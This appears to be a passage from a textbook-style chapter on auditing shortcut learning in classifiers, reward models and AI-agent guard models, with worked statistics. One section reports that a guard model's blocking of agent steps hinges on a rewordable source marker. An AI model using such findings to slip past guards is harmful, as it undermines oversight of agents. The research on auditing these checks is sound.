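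An auditor can only edit a feature that someone has thought of. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated that step for text. They audited two small, older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. The procedure works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a line of code, so that software can check any example for it.
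2. Language models and software repair or discard faulty patterns and merge duplicates. This cut 625 candidates to 172.
3. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, provided that the association reappears in held-out examples. The ten highest-scoring patterns went forward.
4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the answer.
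5. A paired t-test compares the audited model's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers that probability by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

The table gives five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

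| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
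| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The editing stage confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, but the pattern with the strongest association failed for both. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. That is true in general, but this pattern is poor evidence for it. Its estimated effect on BERT is almost as large as that of negation, but it was tested on 27 pairs, while negation passed easily with 421. They calculate a power of 0.34 for the 27 pairs, which corresponds to a test at the 5% level. At the 1% level they used, the power was about 0.15, and they would have needed about 120 pairs to reach 80%.

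Film reviews provide better evidence. Lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible" had odds ratios averaging about 5, but removing the words changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 lists tested passed. But an edit that removes "excellent" and keeps the review favourable has to praise the film in some other way, so the result suggests that BERT treats these words much like their synonyms rather than ignoring praise.

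On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten patterns passed. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so most people would call this feature genuine. Religious words are a more plausible shortcut, and removing them lowered the probability by 43.0 points. Both figures are upper limits because each edit removed all the listed patterns in a comment together.

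### Making a correct answer longer

The earlier audit of a judge that seemed to reward length went wrong because its quality ratings were noisy. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided such ratings by using school mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem they prepared a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often each of five reward models scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. If length does not override correctness, this rate should be the same for both versions.

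All five reward models showed a significant difference, but the direction varied. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the short version and much better with the long one. Several newer models did worse with the long version. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

A correlation would have given a different impression of Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that overcorrect. On a separate set of ordinary answers, its scores rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.27). Longer answers in that set may be better, or length may affect the model's scores differently outside mathematics.

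Using an incorrect solution for comparison also makes the test fairer. A reader could reasonably prefer a short solution to one padded to almost three times its length, so a reward model with the same preference isn't necessarily flawed. Ranking a wrong solution above a right one because the right one is long is much harder to defend. However, a small language model wrote the longer versions, and if it introduced mistakes, low scores for those solutions would look like a penalty on length.

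The same design works for other features. When Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

### A cue that predicts the label and a cue that changes the decision

Some AI agents act through software tools, and developers may use a second model, called a guard, to approve or block each step. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, audited the benchmarks that test these guards. They asked whether a simple cue predicts the benchmark's labels, whether a guard's decisions are associated with the cue, and whether changing the cue changes the decisions. A yes to one question is a reason to ask the next, but does not answer it.

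In one benchmark, the average length of the agent's commands alone separated attacks from honest work with an AUC of 0.910. This doesn't show that any guard uses length.

In another benchmark, a marker identifies text that came from an outside source. Among steps labelled safe, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of those with the marker and 0.4% of those without it. To test the marker itself, Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded it in 64 steps, half of them safe and half unsafe. They ran every version three times in mixed order, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. They included a placebo edit that changed only the formatting, then repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Luna.

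| Measurement (percentage points, with 95% range) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Extra blocking of safe steps that have the marker | 74.1 (68.7 to 79.8) | 10.5 (7.2 to 14.1) |
| Change in blocking after rewording the marker | −8.3 (−15.1 to −2.5) | 0.0 (−3.1 to 3.2) |
| The same, minus the effect of the placebo | −6.8 (−12.8 to −1.6) | −1.0 (−4.8 to 2.6) |

The first two rows are not directly comparable. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the whole change came from the safe steps, where it was 16.7 points. The edit also reworded the marker but kept its meaning. Some of the remaining gap may come from that meaning, which a guard may be right to consider, and some from other differences between marked and unmarked steps.

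Even so, rewording one marker raised Haiku's measured accuracy on these steps from 73.4% to 81.8%. Luna's decisions were also associated with the marker, but rewording it had no measurable effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that nobody checked blind whether the edits left the right decision unchanged.

### How edits go wrong

An edit can alter the genuine feature along with the spurious one. A reviewer checked 100 of the edits that Ravuru and Srivastava's software had accepted and found that 94 kept the right answer. For sentence pairs, 45 out of 50 did. The failures included softening "never" to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into something weaker.

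A small share of bad edits can produce a false positive. Suppose a model doesn't use negation as a shortcut, but 10% of the edits remove the contradiction. If the model correctly lowers its probability of "contradicts" by 80 points on those edits and doesn't react to the others, the average change is −8 points, about the same as the effect reported for negation. The actual bad edits probably explain much less than 8 points, because their failures were subtle and, on a lenient reading, all 50 edits kept the answer. An auditor can check by asking people who haven't seen the model's output to judge the edits, then repeating the test without the ones they reject.

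An auditor can't edit some features without changing others. A tag can be cut out of an X-ray, but changing a hospital's typical contrast also changes how the bones look. Crude edits can also produce images unlike anything the model saw in training. Hinns and Martens (2025) warn in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that simple changes such as blurring often work poorly with modern large image models.

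Edits can also miss a shortcut. If the hand classifier can recognise the hospital from either the tag or a distinctive film border, removing the tag may not change its prediction, because the border remains. Adding the tag to films from other hospitals might reveal the shortcut, so both edits are worth testing.

An edit also can't test a feature that nobody has proposed. The patterns in *UNMASK* have to fit in a line of code, which rules out features such as topic and writing style. The toxicity dataset records eight demographic identities, and the patterns covered six but missed "male" and "female". In one part of a dataset of preferences between answers, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether those data are free of surface cues or contain cues that their code can't express.

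### Pooling saliency maps with OSCAR

When a feature is too diffuse to edit, an auditor can pool saliency maps instead. A single map is weak evidence, but random variation between images averages out over a dataset, as random error does over raters. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, turned this idea into a statistical test called OSCAR. For the hand classifier and a suspected reliance on the hospital, it would work as follows:

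1. Train two more networks. The baseline network learns to judge age from films in which every age band has the same mix of hospitals. The attribute network learns to identify the hospital.
2. Compute a saliency map for each of the three networks on every test film.
3. Divide the films into a grid, average the saliency within each region, and rank the regions of each film from most to least important.
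4. Take the median rank of each region over all the films. This gives one ranking of regions per network.
5. Calculate how closely the classifier's ranking matches the attribute network's, after removing what the baseline's ranking predicts about each. This is a partial correlation.
6. Shuffle the regions 10,000 times and recalculate, to see how often chance alone produces a correlation as large.

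Write T for the audited classifier, A for the attribute network and B for the baseline. The partial correlation is

(r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

If T and A correlate at 0.6, T and B at 0.7, and A and B at 0.3, the partial correlation between T and A, controlling for B, is 0.57. The classifier shares much of its ranking with the hospital network for reasons that the baseline's ranking doesn't explain. Another map shows how much each region contributes to the partial correlation.

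Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three datasets. The labels were hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The attribute was gender for the faces and sex for the X-rays and brain scans. In the face and X-ray datasets, only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the link between label and attribute. Partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three datasets. As the researchers added more images that broke the link, the correlation fell towards zero for chest X-rays and became negative for faces.

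By contrast, the patient's sex could be predicted about as well from the internal features of the biased X-ray network (AUC 0.924) as from those of the balanced one (0.909). The partial correlation therefore responded to a change in reliance on sex that a test of what the network encodes would have missed.

The baseline in this test is a noisy control and can cause the same problem as a noisy quality rating. Suppose the hand classifier ignores the hospital, and its ranking and the baseline's are both imperfect measures of where the bone evidence lies, each with a reliability of 0.6. If the hospital network's ranking correlates at 0.5 with the true location of that evidence, the expected partial correlation is 0.21 instead of zero.

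Shuffling may also make such a result look too certain. One of the grids has 196 regions, so a correlation of about 0.14 is significant. But the maps came from Grad-CAM, which for a standard ResNet-50 produces only a 7 × 7 grid that software then enlarges. With 49 separate values, the threshold would be about 0.28. Correlations above 0.76 far exceed both thresholds, and the fall to zero or below on more balanced data suggests that the bias was small in these tests. These problems matter more for an auditor who finds a partial correlation of 0.2, which exceeds the first threshold but not the second.

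### Several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR produces one ranking for the whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that appears in different places or only in some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues therefore calculate the partial correlation separately for each image in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026). Each image gets a shortcut map, showing the regions responsible for the match with the attribute network, and a task map, showing those responsible for the match with the baseline.

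They then look for recurring patterns in these maps. K-means clustering assigns each image to a single group, while non-negative matrix factorisation represents each image as a blend of several patterns.

Researchers introduced links between label and attribute in five datasets and tested whether grouping images helped to find errors. They formed the groups and calculated their error rates on half of the test images, then ranked the other half by predicted risk. The 20% of images ranked riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors, so a reviewer with little time could start with those.

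They also masked an eighth of each image and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives some results, in percentage points, for masks based on the groups.

| Images and network | Accuracy without a mask | Shortcut regions masked | Random regions masked | Task regions masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet | 89.1% | +1.3 | −8.7 | −26.5 |
| Chest X-rays, vision transformer | 79.8% | +1.1 | −6.5 | −11.3 |
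| Tissue slides, ResNet | 84.7% | −4.1 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet | 79.7% | −0.3 | −3.6 | −2.5 |

For birds and chest X-rays, the maps separate the two kinds of region well. For tissue slides and skin lesions, masking the task regions reduced performance about as much as masking random ones. The researchers suggest that source-related cues in these images, such as staining and colour, are spread too widely for a spatial mask to isolate. The random masks serve as a necessary placebo, because without them a loss of 6 points might look like proof that the network relies on the masked region.

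A region can score highly on the maps because both networks rank it lower than expected, so a high score does not always mean the classifier uses it. The method also tests only one named attribute at a time.

### A detection curve for a watermark

A fixed grid works poorly for a watermark that can appear in any corner. Hinns and Martens instead pool saliency by named parts. Segmentation software finds parts such as eyes, mane and watermark in each image. The auditor then averages the saliency within each part, ranks the parts, and averages the ranks over many images.

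To see how much reliance the method can detect, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and varied the share of zebra training pictures that carried a watermark. The watermark ranked clearly high among the 12 parts once about 15% of those pictures carried it. Accuracy with and without watermarks stayed fairly similar until the share passed 25%. Above that share, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy grew from 3.6 points to 50, where the network called every picture with a watermark a zebra and every picture without one a horse.

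In this experiment, the saliency ranks revealed weak reliance at lower watermark shares, and the accuracy gap better showed how strong the reliance was. But comparing overall accuracy makes poor use of paired pictures. The watermark affects only the zebras, which are half of the test set, so a gap of 3.6 points means that the network's answer changed for about 7% of them. If all the changes go the same way, six are enough for a significant result in an exact version of McNemar's test, and about 110 pairs of zebra pictures would give an 80% chance of at least six changes. A paired test might therefore have detected the watermark at lower shares as well. The 15% threshold could also shift in another training run, since there was only one network for each share.

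### What people still have to decide

All of these designs depend on human judgment somewhere, though language models now do part of the work.

| Design | Who proposes the feature | Who checks that the edit is fair | Who decides that the feature is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UNMASK* | GPT-4o | A second language model, with one person checking 100 edits | GPT-4o, following a written definition |
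| Longer correct answers | The researchers | The researchers, through their instructions for rewriting | The researchers |
| Benchmark audit | The researchers | The researchers, through fixed rules for editing | Left open |
| OSCAR and its extension | The researchers, by choosing an attribute | No edit needed for the correlation | The researchers |
| Saliency by named parts | ChatGPT and the researchers, by listing the parts | No edit | The researchers |

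A gap in the list of proposed features lowers the sensitivity of the whole audit. If the list contains 75% of a model's real shortcuts and each test has a power of 95%, the audit finds about 71% of the real shortcuts. Testing more films can raise that share to 75% at most.

Misjudging whether an edit is fair can lead to either a false alarm or a missed shortcut. If checkers accept edits that alter the genuine feature, a sound model will look defective. Adding pairs only makes this false result more certain, because the new pairs contain the same share of bad edits. Checkers who are too strict leave fewer pairs, which lowers the power. If they reject mainly difficult cases, the remaining pairs may also misrepresent how the model behaves on those cases.

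A mistake about whether a feature is spurious changes the verdict even when the measurement is perfect. Suppose edits correctly establish that a model uses 100 features, of which 20 are spurious. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 will label 24 of them as shortcuts, including 8 that are genuine. Voting among crowd workers would not correct this if they share a misconception about the subject. But because there are only 100 features to judge, rather than thousands of films, the auditor can have specialists examine each one.
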